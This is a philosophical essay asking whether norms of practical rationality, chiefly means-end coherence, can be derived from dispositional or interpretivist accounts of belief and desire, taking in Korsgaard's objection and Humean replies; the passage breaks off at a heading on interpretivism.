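# Whether norms of practical rationality can be grounded in non-normative accounts of belief and desire

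## The question and the terms it needs

Practical rationality is the rationality of what people intend, prefer and do, as distinct from what they believe. Most philosophers think it has norms, which are standards by which intentions, preferences and actions count as rational or irrational. People violate these norms when, for example, they fail to take the means to their own ends, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Philosophers disagree about where the norms come from. Some try to explain them by what beliefs and desires are, using only descriptive terms, such as a desire's causes, effects, function and history. The question here is whether such an explanation can work.

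One simple example can illustrate most of the argument. Mara intends to be at an appointment at nine o'clock and believes that she will get there only if she decides now to take the 8:10 train. She does not decide to take it, though she has not changed her mind about the appointment and has no doubts about the timetable. Something has gone wrong with Mara, and we can see this without knowing what the appointment is for.

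### Means-end coherence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes this kind of failure exactly. A person is means-end incoherent at a time t if she intends at t to E, believes at t that she will E only if she intends at t to M, and does not intend at t to M. Otherwise she is means-end coherent. Let E be attending the appointment at nine and M be taking the 8:10 train, and count deciding to take the train as forming the intention to take it. Mara then meets all three conditions for incoherence.

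The exact wording matters because looser versions would count coherent people as incoherent. The belief has to concern a necessary means, because if Mara thought that a taxi would also get her there, she could ignore the train without incoherence. She must also believe that intending the means is necessary, not just that the means must come about. A dentist may believe that she will remove a tooth only if she causes pain, but she need not intend the pain, since she expects to remove the tooth whether she intends the pain or not. She does need to intend to use her instruments. The word "now" is needed because a new doctoral student need not intend today to submit her final paperwork, provided she trusts herself to intend it when the time comes. Joseph Raz noted that opportunities for real incoherence may therefore be quite rare. That seems right, since much of what looks like incoherence in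 daily life is only delay, though Mara believes she has no time left to delay.

Mara would still be incoherent if her belief were false, for instance if the railway had added an 8:25 train she had not heard of. Wanting the end is not enough for the norm to apply. Many people want an expensive car but do not intend to do the sort of job that would pay for one, and they are not incoherent.

Mara can resolve the conflict by deciding to take the train, giving up the appointment, or revising her belief about what getting there requires. Brunero's statement of the norm in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality* allows all three. It requires that a conditional hold of the person: if she intends an end, and thinks she will achieve it only by intending a certain means, then she intends that means too. Philosophers call this requirement wide-scope because it covers the whole conditional. It forbids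 a combination of attitudes without specifying which one has to change. A narrow-scope version would require Mara, given her intention and her belief, to intend to take the train. The difference matters more when someone has a bad end, because the narrow-scope version would require that person to intend the means she believes necessary for it.

### Coherence and reasons

A reason, as used here, is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an attitude. What coherence requires of a person can differ from what the person has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates this with a case adapted from Stephen Darwall's book *Impartial Reason* (1983). Jo intends to murder Jay as violently as possible and believes that this requires a cleaver. If Jo also intends to use a cleaver, Jo's attitudes are coherent, but on most views nothing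 counts in favour of what Jo is about to do. If Jo does not intend to use a cleaver, Jo is incoherent in much the way Mara is, but it would be grotesque to infer that Jo therefore has a strong reason to use one. Philosophers call that inference bootstrapping, because it would let people create reasons for themselves merely by adopting an end.

Even someone who thinks that all reasons come from desires, and who may therefore reject the claim that Jo has no reason, needs the distinction between being coherent and having a reason. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin is coherent if he intends to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he has no reason to do so, because the bottle contains petrol.

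Judgements of coherence are also easier to make. Two people who disagree about whether an end is worth pursuing can still agree that it is incoherent to intend the end without intending what one believes to be the means. Mara has strong reason to catch the train if her appointment is with a heart surgeon, and reason to stay at home if it is with a swindler, but the judgement about her coherence is the same in both cases.

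Some philosophers, including Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, still connect coherence to reasons. They argue that attitudes are incoherent when, whatever the situation, at least one of them must go against the person's reasons. Critics answer with cases where the reasons leave a choice open. Suppose your reasons allow you to go to the supermarket but do not require it, and you can get there only by bicycle. Your reasons then don't seem to rule out any one of these: intending to go, believing that you must cycle to get there, and not intending to cycle. Yet the three together are incoherent. The example is strong enough to justify keeping coherence and reasons separate at the outset.

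### Belief, desire and the Humean theory of motivation

Philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by direction of fit. According to Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, the content of a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit the content of a desire. If Mara learns that the 8:10 does not run on Sundays, the mismatch is a ground for changing her belief. If she notices at 8:55 that she is nowhere near her appointment, it is a ground for changing where she is, and she can keep the desire.

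Intention resembles desire in this respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* likens intentions to an architect's blueprints, and beliefs to sketches of a building that already stands. But intentions are not just strong desires. It isn't odd for Mara to want both to be at her appointment and to spend the whole morning in bed, but it would be odd for her to intend both when she knows she can't do both.

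According to the Humean theory of motivation, every action comes from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, and belief alone does not motivate anyone. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, divides the theory into two claims. The first is that desire is necessary for action, and that no other mental state is necessary except a means-end belief. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. Smith argues that motivation requires desire because to have a motive is to have a goal, and a goal is something the world is supposed to fit. Beliefs cannot play this role because they have the opposite direction of fit, meaning that they are supposed to fit the world.

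The theory concerns motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted but need not count in favour of the action. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gives the example of someone standing on another person's foot. The pain is a reason to get off, but the culprit stays put because of a desire to hurt the other person and a belief that this hurts. Holton also notes that the theory is trivially true if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire. If desires instead have distinctive features, intentions may be counterexamples, since they plausibly move people too, and people control their intentions in a way they do not control their desires.

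Even if the theory is true, it describes what would move Mara if she set out for the station. It does not imply that she will set out, let alone that she is irrational if she stays at home. Every action can need a desire and a belief without every such pair producing an action. A norm would have to come from something else.

### What Hume himself claimed

The theory is named after David Hume, whose *Treatise of Human Nature* appeared in 1739–40, but his own claims about reason go well beyond the theory. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argued that reason discovers causes and effects, and that these discoveries matter only to someone who already cares about the cause or the effect. The impulse to act comes from passion, which for him includes desire and emotion, and reason only directs it. He therefore wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

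Hume also concluded that passions, volitions and actions cannot be contrary to reason. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he describes reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood, and passions, volitions and actions cannot be true or false because they do not represent anything. People call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when someone chooses inadequate means through a mistake about causes and effects. Even then, strictly speaking, the fault lies in the judgement. In Hume's notorious example, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger does not go against reason. Not all of Hume's followers accept his view of ends. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his own earlier answer to whether and why intrinsic desires are open to reasoned criticism, and looks for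 a better one in the metaphysics of agency.

Hume's treatment works for the man with the petrol, whose only mistake is about what is in the bottle, but not for Mara, who has made no mistake about trains. In John Broome's starker example, a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he will escape only if he intends to go through the open window. He intends to live, yet he sits singing on the windowsill until the flames reach him. Smith's example is someone who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting before him is one, but has no desire to buy it. There may be nothing wrong with his beliefs or with how he infers one from another. Smith concludes that there is a norm on forming desires that no norm on belief can replace, much as there is a norm on inference (believe q if you believe p and believe that p implies q) in addition to the norm of believing what is true. One can therefore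 accept the Humean theory of motivation, as Smith does, and reject Hume's account of irrationality.

Several interpreters, including Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard, read Hume as denying that there are any norms of practical reason, even the instrumental one. Kieran Setiya disputes that reading.

### Other norms

Mara could go wrong in other ways. She might intend to be at her appointment at nine and at home at nine to let the plumber in, while believing that she cannot do both. That violates consistency of intentions. She might believe that she ought to cancel the appointment but not intend to cancel it, which philosophers call akrasia or weakness of will. Or she might prefer the train to the bus, the bus to a taxi and a taxi to the train. That violates preference coherence, which requires preferences to satisfy conditions such as transitivity, so that a single utility function (an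 assignment of numbers to outcomes) can represent them.

One explanation may not cover all of these. A person with circular preferences may still intend, at every moment, whatever she believes her current end requires. An account of means-end coherence might therefore not cover her preferences, and an account of preference might not cover intentions.

### What makes an account non-normative

A non-normative account describes a mental state without using normative terms such as "ought", "reason" or "correct". For example, Holton reports that Smith treats a desire as a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. Other accounts appeal to biological function, or to a history of learning in which reward strengthened some dispositions and weakened others.

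The explanation of direction of fit given above described contents as "supposed to" fit the world and mismatches as "a ground for" changing one thing and not another. Both phrases are normative on their face. A non-normative account that uses direction of fit has to restate it in terms of what beliefs and desires in fact tend to do, and some philosophers doubt that this is possible. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) raises difficulties for two existing analyses, Smith's and Lloyd Humberstone's, and concludes that we should understand the notion in normative terms. If that is correct, an explanation of rational norms that starts from direction of fit has a norm among its premises.

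The term "practical belief" can mean a belief about what an action would bring about, such as Mara's belief about the train. On some theories it can also mean an intention, understood as a belief about what one will do. Neither sense covers beliefs about what one ought to do. Mara might well believe that she ought to take the train, but an explanation that began with that belief would presuppose the notion of "ought" it was meant to explain.

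Much of the motive for insisting on descriptive terms is a picture of the world in which science finds causes and dispositions but no free-standing values. To people who hold this picture, the instrumental norm has seemed the one harmless norm, because it doesn't judge anyone's ends. But, as the entry on practical reason in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the instrumental principle is itself an objective norm, since it applies to people whether or not they want to comply with it. It therefore needs a special defence if there is no room in nature for objective norms.

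Hume stated the difficulty in its classic form, in a passage that others have reprinted under the title *An Observation which may be found of some importance*. He complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how the second follow from the first, although an "ought" "expresses some new relation or affirmation" and so needs explaining. Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, notes that the interpretation of the passage is controversial, even though the slogan that "is" does not entail "ought" is now called Hume's Law. Much the same difficulty arises for rationality. To say that Mara has one intention, has a certain belief and lacks another intention is to describe her. To say that she is irrational is to criticize her, and to say that she ought to do something about it is to make a further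 claim. A grounding has to show how descriptive facts could make the other two claims true, and a complete list of Mara's mental states does not show that by itself.

### Three demands on a grounding

It helps to judge every proposal by the same three demands. Philosophers press each demand separately, but grouping them is this report's own way of organizing the debate.

A grounding must yield the right norm, and Hume's account of unreasonable action does not. It does not count the man on the windowsill as unreasonable, though he is plainly irrational. It does count as unreasonable someone who intends to get to Memphis, wrongly believes that he must intend to stay on a certain motorway, and so intends to stay on it, though his attitudes are perfectly coherent.

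It must also allow for the norm to be broken. The entry on practical reason credits Douglas Lavin with the point that an "ought" nobody could violate is not really an "ought". Kant wrote that whoever wills the end also wills the indispensable means, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. Without that qualification, the claim would be about what willing is, and Mara would count as never having intended to keep her appointment rather than as irrational.

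A grounding account must also explain why the norm has authority over the agent. Philippa Foot pointed out that the rules of a club, such as a dress code, can apply to someone who has no reason to follow them. So it is not enough to show that Mara has violated a standard. The account must explain why the charge of irrationality should matter to her on this particular morning. A general benefit from being a coherent sort of person would not settle that, because a reason to have a disposition need not be a reason to act on it every time. Some philosophers hold that coherence has no such authority. On their view there is nothing that could meet this third demand, but they must still explain why coherence seems to have authority.

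The last two demands are hard to meet together. The more tightly an account ties the norm to what intending is, the easier it is to explain why someone with an intention cannot dismiss the norm, but the harder it is to explain how anyone could have the intention and break the norm. If the account loosens the tie and describes only what people with such intentions usually do, it can show that Mara is unusual but not that she has broken a norm.

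## Belief and desire defined by what they cause

The simplest non-normative accounts define belief and desire by what they lead people to do. They rely on dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way in suitable circumstances. A glass is fragile because it tends to break when struck, and it is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Similarly, Mara can want to be at her appointment even while she is asleep.

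### Stalnaker's definitions

The best-known definitions of this kind are from Robert Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984). On his proposal, a person desires that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about in a world where her beliefs were true. *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), a blog post on an essay by Graham Oddie, quotes this definition of desire. Stalnaker also proposed that a person believes that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires in a world where P and her other beliefs were true. For example, Mara wants to be at her appointment if she tends to do what would get her there, assuming she is right about the trains. She believes that the 8:10 is running if she tends to do what would get her what she wants, assuming it is running.

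Neither definition contains a normative word. Each uses the term the other defines, so nobody could use one alone to work out what a person believes or wants. Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, usually accept this. They treat the two definitions as one description of a system with two kinds of state, and say a person has beliefs and desires if she has states that fit the description.

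Both halves have roots in the work of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In "Facts and Propositions" (1927) he considered a chicken that avoids caterpillars of a certain kind because of unpleasant experiences with them. The chicken has no language, but Ramsey thought we could say it believes the caterpillars are poisonous and mean by this something about how it behaves. In "Truth and Probability" (1926) he assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He offered this only as a useful approximation to human psychology, and a theory of irrationality has to deal with cases where the approximation fails.

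The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why these accounts refer to dispositions and not just to what people try to get. Janet may crave a yellow mango when she has none in the house and doesn't feel like going shopping. She isn't trying to get a mango, but she would if it were more convenient, which is enough for her to be disposed to get one.

Keeping norms out of a theory like this takes some care. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, criticizes a version of the Humean theory of motivation that Ralph Wedgwood discusses. On that version, all motivation comes in part from desires that people are not rationally required to have. If reason required everyone to want pleasure, the theory would imply that the desire for pleasure could not motivate anyone on its own. That is absurd, because whether a desire moves people does not depend on whether reason requires it.

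Dispositions might also explain direction of fit without saying that beliefs are "supposed to" fit the world. Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, quotes Smith's proposal that a belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to last and to dispose the person to bring p about. If Mara reads a notice that the 8:10 has broken down, she will tend to stop believing that it is on its way, but her desire to be at her appointment will tend to last and may lead her to look for a taxi.

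Petersson gives examples of desires that don't fit this pattern. Hume noticed that the absence of what we want sometimes strengthens a desire and sometimes weakens it. Other desires last even when we can see that we already have what we want. Richard Brandt defined happiness as a state that disposes a person to remain in it, and a happy person wants to remain happy while she is still happy. Whether a desire fades or lasts therefore depends partly on what it is a desire for. Petersson suspects that philosophers like the metaphor of fit because it carries the norm that reason may criticize someone's choice of means but not her most basic desires. He prefers to talk directly about patterns of dispositions. Stalnaker's definitions are already stated in terms of such patterns, so they don't depend on finding a descriptive meaning for "direction of fit".

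### From the definitions to a law

The definitions imply something about means and ends. To show this, we can assume for now that Mara's intention to be at her appointment includes a desire to be there, and that she thinks she can still get there.

1. Mara desires to be at her appointment at nine.
2. By the definition of desire, she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to get her there in a world where her beliefs were true.
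3. She believes that she will get there only if she takes the 8:10 train.
4. So in a world where her beliefs were true, nothing she could do would get her there unless it included taking the train.
5. So the ways of acting mentioned in step 2 all include taking the train.
6. So she is disposed to take the train, and she will take it if the circumstances are suitable and nothing interferes.

More generally, agents tend to take the means they believe necessary for what they want. I will call this the means-end law. It follows from the definitions of belief and desire, not from observing people. If Mara had no tendency at all to do what she thought would get her to the appointment, then by Stalnaker's definition she would not want to be there.

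The law needs a more general form to cover uncertainty and competing desires. In *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Sinhababu (2011) proposes that agents do whatever maximizes expected desire satisfaction. An action's expected desire satisfaction is found by multiplying the strength of each desire by the probability the agent assigns to the action satisfying it, then adding the results. He uses probabilities because people take gambles. Someone might pay $1 for a 1 percent chance of $500, which is worth $5 on average. She doesn't believe that she will win, so a theory based only on what would happen if her beliefs were true has trouble explaining why she buys the ticket.

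### Dispositions that are not desires

Oddie objects that Stalnaker's definition counts too much as desire. Suppose a demon has put a chip in a man's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. He is disposed to act in ways that would result in radios being on, so by the definition he wants them on, even though he may not care about radios at all.

A functionalist can reply that a desire must have other effects too. On Sinhababu's account, a desire also causes pleasure when its satisfaction comes to seem more likely or when the person vividly imagines it, and displeasure in the opposite cases. It also usually directs her attention towards things she associates with what she wants. The man with the chip need not feel or notice anything of this kind, so he need not have a desire.

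The example also shows that a disposition to take certain means isn't enough to make failing to take them a fault. If the chip failed one morning and the man walked past a radio without turning it on, he wouldn't have done what he is disposed to do, but nobody would call him irrational. The extra effects would distinguish real desires from what the chip produces, but they wouldn't obviously explain the fault either, because an effect such as disappointment at the silent radio would be one more fact about what the man's state causes.

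Another difficulty is that people rarely want something in just any form. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) describe Millie, who says truthfully that she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She believes that she can drink milk only by drinking that, but she is not disposed to drink it. Grant and Phillips-Brown keep the principle that agents are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, or a weaker version with an "other things equal" clause. They conclude that only some ways of drinking milk would satisfy Millie's desire, so the words "drink milk" don't fully specify what would satisfy her.

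This seems right about Millie, who is not irrational, but it makes it harder to say what is wrong with Mara. If Mara does not take the train, someone could say she only ever wanted to get to her appointment without having to take a crowded train. Then, like Millie, she would have no disposition to take the only means available, and no conflict. To show that this description is wrong, we need evidence of what Mara wants besides what she does this morning.

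The law also covers everything that people want, whereas means-end coherence concerns only what they intend. Wallace (2001) says in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* that there is no genuine requirement to take the necessary means to ends that one merely desires. People who want an expensive car but do not take the job to pay for it would violate a norm taken directly from the law. A defender could try to fix this by counting only what a person wants most as her ends, but that leads to the main objection to the approach.

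### Korsgaard's objection

The objection comes from Korsgaard (1997), who defends a Kantian view of practical reason. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, she argues that philosophers in Hume's tradition cannot explain how anyone could be guided by the principle of taking the means to one's ends. Her reason, in a sentence Sinhababu quotes, is that on Hume's view "The person's ends are taken to be revealed in his conduct." We can reconstruct the argument in six steps.

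1. A person's end is whatever she wants most.
2. What she wants most is whatever she actually pursues.
3. So a person always pursues her end, by whatever means she believes will achieve it.
4. So nobody can fail, by her own lights, to take the means to her end.
5. A principle can guide a person only if she could fail, by her own lights, to follow it.
6. So the principle of taking the means to one's ends cannot guide anyone.

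The phrase "by her own lights" sets aside factual mistakes, such as misreading a timetable.

Suppose Mara is still in bed when the 8:10 leaves. According to the first two premises, what she wants most is to stay in bed, so that is her end, and she is taking effective means to it. Being at her appointment is not her end, even if she says it is. The premises therefore rule out the original description of Mara, on which she keeps her end but fails to take the means.

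Korsgaard's example is Howard, who is in his thirties and needs a course of injections now to live past fifty. He refuses because injections horrify him. He is not mistaken about the medicine, has no secret wish to die young, and agrees that a long and happy life is a greater good than avoiding the needle. Howard seems to be a clear case of practical irrationality. But if his ends are whatever his conduct shows them to be, his refusal shows only that he wants to avoid injections more than he wants to live past fifty.

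A dispositional account need not accept premise 2. A fragile glass packed in foam does not break when it falls, but it is still fragile. Likewise, Mara may be disposed to take the train and still not take it. The objection as stated therefore works only against someone who identifies what a person wants most with what she actually does, or who reads the means-end law as having no exceptions.

Even if the law allows exceptions, it could not guide Mara. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, considers what an "ought" could mean if principles of reason only describe how certain judgements affect the will. On this view, if I tell you that you ought to see a dentist about a tooth, I mean only that you would be motivated to go if you understood that your happiness depended on it. That is a prediction rather than a recommendation. If Mara asks herself at eight o'clock whether to get up, she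 could agree that people in her position usually do and still have to decide whether to do so herself.

### Whether a norm must be breakable

Step 5 of the argument assumes that a norm can guide people only if they can break it. The idea has some appeal, and Fix illustrates it in *The Error Condition* (2019) by comparing a law of nature with a traffic law. A supposed law of gravity would be false if fruit fell faster than it allowed, but a traffic law remains in force when someone in America drives on the left. The means-end law has to be of one kind or the other. If Mara's staying in bed would count against it, then it describes agents, and something else must explain why she, rather than the law, is at fault.

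It is less clear exactly what has to be possible. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, distinguishes three versions of the condition, which Fix sets out. On the logical version, an agent is subject to a principle only if some kind of action would violate it, though she need not be able to do anything of that kind herself. On the weak version, she must be able to violate the principle, but the cause does not matter and could be an error in her beliefs. On the strong version, she must be able to violate it through a practical error, one that does not come from a defect in her theoretical reasoning.

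Korsgaard's argument needs the strong version. Suppose the principle required people to take the means that will actually achieve their ends. Someone who drinks petrol thinking it is gin would violate that principle, so it would pass the weak test even if Hume were right that all unreasonable action comes from false belief. Howard and Mara matter to Korsgaard's argument because nothing is wrong with their beliefs.

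Lavin rejects the strong version. According to Fix, he objects that it rules out a perfectly rational agent, one who always acts correctly. He also argues that it doesn't fit with the view that being able to act consists partly in being able to follow certain principles. If being able to act also consists partly in being able to violate those principles, it is no longer clear why acting should commit anyone to following them. Fix thinks this second argument works against the weak version as well. He traces the problem to the assumption that following and violating a principle are two activities on a par, like standing and sitting. If they were, an agent would need to know which of the two to do, and any principle that told her would itself be one she could follow or violate. Fix thinks instead that there is a single activity and a violation is a defective case of it, as getting a sum wrong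 is a defective case of adding.

Lavin's more lenient condition helps someone who wants to derive the norm from Stalnaker's definitions when an agent's dispositions merely happen never to fail. We could say that a perfectly reliable traveller is subject to the same norm as Mara, since we can describe what it would be for the traveller to break it. The condition does not help if the definitions leave no exceptions to the means-end law. In that case, anyone who believed that an end required a certain means, and failed to pursue that means, would not have the end. Violating the norm would be logically impossible, so the account would not satisfy even the logical version.

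The account therefore needs to allow for failures, and doing so without adding a norm is harder. Stephen Finlay argues in *Against All Reason?* that no reading of the instrumental norm both allows violations and makes it reasonable to expect compliance. Three replies to Korsgaard try to allow for failures in different ways.

### Lasting strength and momentary force

Sinhababu accepts that desires both cause actions and determine which actions are rational. He avoids Korsgaard's conclusion by measuring desires differently for the two purposes. What a person does depends on how much force her desires have when she acts, while what is rational for her to do depends on how strong her desires are as lasting dispositions.

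The two can differ because vivid perceptions and images add force to a desire. Hume observed that people imagine nearby things more vividly than distant ones, and that a near good can cause a violent passion where a remote one causes a calm one. Howard probably pictures the needle much more vividly than he pictures himself at sixty. His aversion to injections may then move him more strongly than his desire for a long life, even though that desire has the greater lasting strength.

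Suppose Ben's desire for good health has a lasting strength of 10, and his desire for cake has a lasting strength of 6. He is certain that one more slice will ruin his health, so he can satisfy only one of the two desires. It is rational to refuse the cake, because his desire for health has the greater lasting strength. Then the smell of a cake in the oven doubles the force of his desire for it from 6 to 12, while the force of his desire for health stays at 10. He eats the cake. In doing so he acts irrationally, although he does what his desires move him most strongly to do.

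The theory can handle risk using the same numbers. Suppose Ben thinks a slice would only reduce his chance of staying healthy by p, between 0 and 1. The expected loss from eating it is then 10p, so eating is irrational when 10p is greater than 6, or when p is greater than 0.6. With the smell in the room he eats whatever the risk, since 10p can never be more than 10 and his desire for cake has a force of 12. If the smell had increased that force only to 9, he would have eaten when p was less than 0.9 and resisted when it was greater. He would then have acted irrationally only for risks between 0.6 and 0.9. When he resists, a calm desire overpowers an inflamed one, which Sinhababu says is what happens when people act resolutely.

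Sinhababu has good evidence that the "lasting strength" of a desire is a psychological quantity, not just a name for what a person ought to be moved by. He says that news of how to meet an old friend would move him a lot, news of how to get chewing gum less, and news of how to get Styrofoam not at all. These differences persist while his beliefs and perceptions come and go, and something has to explain them. We also ascribe lasting desires in ordinary talk. We say that a sleeping man wants to quit smoking more than he wants to smoke, even if we know he would light up in a smoky bar. The strength of his desire to quit explains why he keeps away from such bars.

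So the theory has an answer to the objection that desire-based accounts make irrationality impossible. It can also explain why people act rationally most of the time, since a desire's lasting strength does much to determine its momentary force. Besides unequal vividness, the theory allows for other sources of failure, such as depression, which may stop a person from acting on her strongest lasting desire.

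Korsgaard had considered a reply like this. She objects that if we say a person should do what she "really" wants and not what she is about to do, we have given the real desires a normative force, and we need a principle of reason to justify it. Sinhababu answers that he doesn't divide desires into rational and irrational ones, and that the Humean theory of rationality doesn't require its supporters to measure desires by their momentary force. He also points out that our judgements about reasons seem to follow the lasting strength of our desires. The smoker is more strongly moved to smoke in the bar than when he is jogging, but he has no more reason to.

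This is a fair defence of Sinhababu's theory of rationality, but that theory is normative, as he says himself. According to the descriptive part, Ben's desire for health has the greater lasting strength, and his desire for cake had the greater force at the time. It doesn't follow whether lasting strength or force at the time makes an action rational. Someone could accept all the psychology and say that lasting strength is merely a measure of what usually moves Ben. The theory also applies to a man with little lasting concern for strangers who sees a child in trouble and gives up his afternoon to help. If his pity gets its force from the vividness of the sight, then on this theory he is irrational in the same way as Ben. Sinhababu could accept that result, but it is not obviously correct, and the descriptive facts cannot settle whether it is.

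The instruction to maximize raises a similar question. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard distinguishes the weight a desire has on its own from the rank it gets once we have worked out how to satisfy as much desire as possible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman has one desire of strength 7 and two others of strengths 5 and 4. She can satisfy the two weaker desires together, but only by giving up the strongest. Maximizing requires her to give it up, because 5 and 4 make 9. The principle of taking the means to one's ends doesn't settle whether a particular end should give way to a larger total, so maximizing needs a further principle.

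Sinhababu's norm also differs from means-end coherence. Suppose Mara has a stronger lasting desire to stay in bed than to be at her appointment. On his theory, it is rational for her to stay in bed. But if she does so without giving up her intention to be at the appointment, she is still means-end incoherent. So the theory may be right about what she should do and still not explain what is wrong with her combination of attitudes.

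### A capacity to be rational

In his reply, "The Explanatory Role of Being Rational" (2009), Smith argues that an action involves not only a belief and a desire but also the exercise of a capacity to be instrumentally rational. An earlier formulation of his, which Sinhababu discusses, already required the desire and the belief to be "appropriately related". The agent has to put the two together before they can cause her to act.

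A well-known example from Donald Davidson shows why acting may require more than a movement caused by belief and desire. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused a movement that satisfies the desire, but he has not let go of the rope intentionally. If acting also requires the exercise of a rational capacity, that exercise is what is missing here.

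The same idea allows for Mara's failure. She has the desire, the belief and the capacity, but she does not exercise the capacity this morning. The means-end law then applies to people insofar as they are exercising that capacity, so her case no longer contradicts it. This seems closer to the facts than the example of the cake, because people sometimes just don't get round to taking the means, even when no rival desire arises.

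Whether appealing to a capacity introduces a norm depends on what a capacity is. One could describe Mara's capacity as a pattern in what she would do. If her appointment had been at ten, she would have caught a later train. If she had believed that only a bus would get her there, she would have caught the bus. That description contains nothing normative. But people do nothing wrong by leaving most of their capacities unused. Mara may be able to hold her breath for a minute or tell a convincing lie, and she is not at fault if she does neither on her way to the station. If being rational is just another pattern she can produce, we still have no explanation of why she should have produced it.

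Fix uses "capacity" in a richer sense, contrasting capacities with what he calls vulnerabilities. Walking is a capacity, which a person can exercise well or badly, whereas exploding when a bomb goes off is a vulnerability, and nobody explodes well or badly. On his view, the exercise of a capacity is by its nature subject to a standard, set by what the capacity is a capacity to do. Someone who is adding 36 and 18 and gets 2 has made a mistake, though 2 would have been correct if she had been dividing.

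This view explains how there can be a fault, but it makes the concept of a capacity normative. Anyone who wants a non-normative account must still explain the standard in descriptive terms. It is also not obvious that the standard applies to Mara, since a person who isn't adding doesn't get her sums wrong. To criticize Mara in this way, we would need to show that when she intends to be at her appointment, she is already exercising the relevant capacity and exercising it badly. Smith and Korsgaard both try to show something like this as part of their constitutivism, the view that norms of rationality follow from what it is to be an agent.

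### Normal conditions

Another reply keeps only beliefs, desires and dispositions, and restricts the means-end law to normal conditions. Laws about dispositions usually need a qualification like this. Salt dissolves in water unless the water is saturated, and agents take the means they believe necessary unless they are exhausted, depressed, distracted or terrified of needles. Mara can then have an ordinary desire to be at her appointment, even though the conditions this morning prevent its usual effect.

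"Normal" could mean "usual", which is a descriptive notion. Mara's conduct is then unusual, but unusual conduct need not be irrational, just as salt that stays undissolved in a saturated solution violates no norm. What is usual also depends on whose conditions we consider. If most people were exhausted and distracted most of the time, failing to take the means could become normal, but we would still call them irrational when they failed.

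"Normal" could also mean that nothing prevents the desire from having its effect, but then the law has too little content. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, makes a related criticism of attempts to connect desires with dispositions. If we describe a disposition's triggering conditions too broadly, a person with a desire will always have the matching disposition, because she would bring about what she wants if she were able to and other things were equal. Similarly, if we count anything that stops Mara from taking the train as an abnormal condition, no behaviour of hers could conflict with the law, and it would not require her to do anything.

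"Normal" can also mean "working as it should", which is usually what a doctor means when she says that a patient's heart is not behaving normally. If we define normal conditions as those in which a person's desires and beliefs work together as they should, we can say that Mara has broken a norm, but only because we put the norm into the definition. The best hope for this reply is to explain "working as it should" by the biological function of desires, which some philosophers think they can describe without normative terms.

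### From explanations to norms

All three replies assume that one can explain actions in Hume's way and treat the norms on action as a separate question. Graham Hubbs argues that one cannot, because a Humean account of how we explain actions commits one to a Humean account of the norms. If he is right, Smith cannot both accept the Humean theory of motivation and reject Hume's account of irrationality.

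Deriving norms from explanations requires a premise that connects them. One candidate appears in what Mark Schroeder calls the Classical Argument, which he states for reasons and Sinhababu adapts to rationality. The first premise of Sinhababu's version is that it is rational to do something only if one is most motivated to do it. The second is that one is most motivated to do something only if one desires it most. The argument concludes that it is always rational to do what one desires most. This conclusion also requires the premise that some available action is always rational, because the first two premises show only that it is never rational to do anything else.

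With that addition the argument is valid, and it would give a Humean a norm derived partly from the theory of motivation. But the first premise produces Korsgaard's problem. If an action can be rational only when the agent is most motivated to do it, and people always do what they are most motivated to do, then nobody ever acts irrationally. Sinhababu therefore rejects that premise. Howard has most reason to have the injections, even though he isn't most motivated to have them.

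Rejecting the premise blocks this route from explanation to norms, so someone can accept the Humean theory of motivation without accepting that people always act rationally. It also gives up the support that the theory of motivation was supposed to provide for the norm. Sinhababu recommends defending the Humean theory of rationality by how well it fits our judgements about particular cases. Following Schroeder, he suggests that it can explain why some reasons are reasons for everyone while others are reasons only for some people. That may be a good argument for the theory, but it starts from what we already judge to be rational rather than from what beliefs and desires cause.

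## Beliefs and desires read off from choices

Interpretivists hold that a person has certain beliefs and desires if the best overall interpretation of her behaviour ascribes them to her, and that a good interpretation has to make her largely rational. Suppose Mara makes an appointment, looks up the trains, tells a friend where she is going and sets an alarm, but is still in bed when her train leaves. Taken alone, her behaviour that morning suggests that she never intended to go, but her behaviour over the whole week suggests that she did. If interpretivists are right, nobody could have beliefs and desires without being rational to some degree, and a norm of rationality might follow from that.

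### Davidson, Lewis and Dennett

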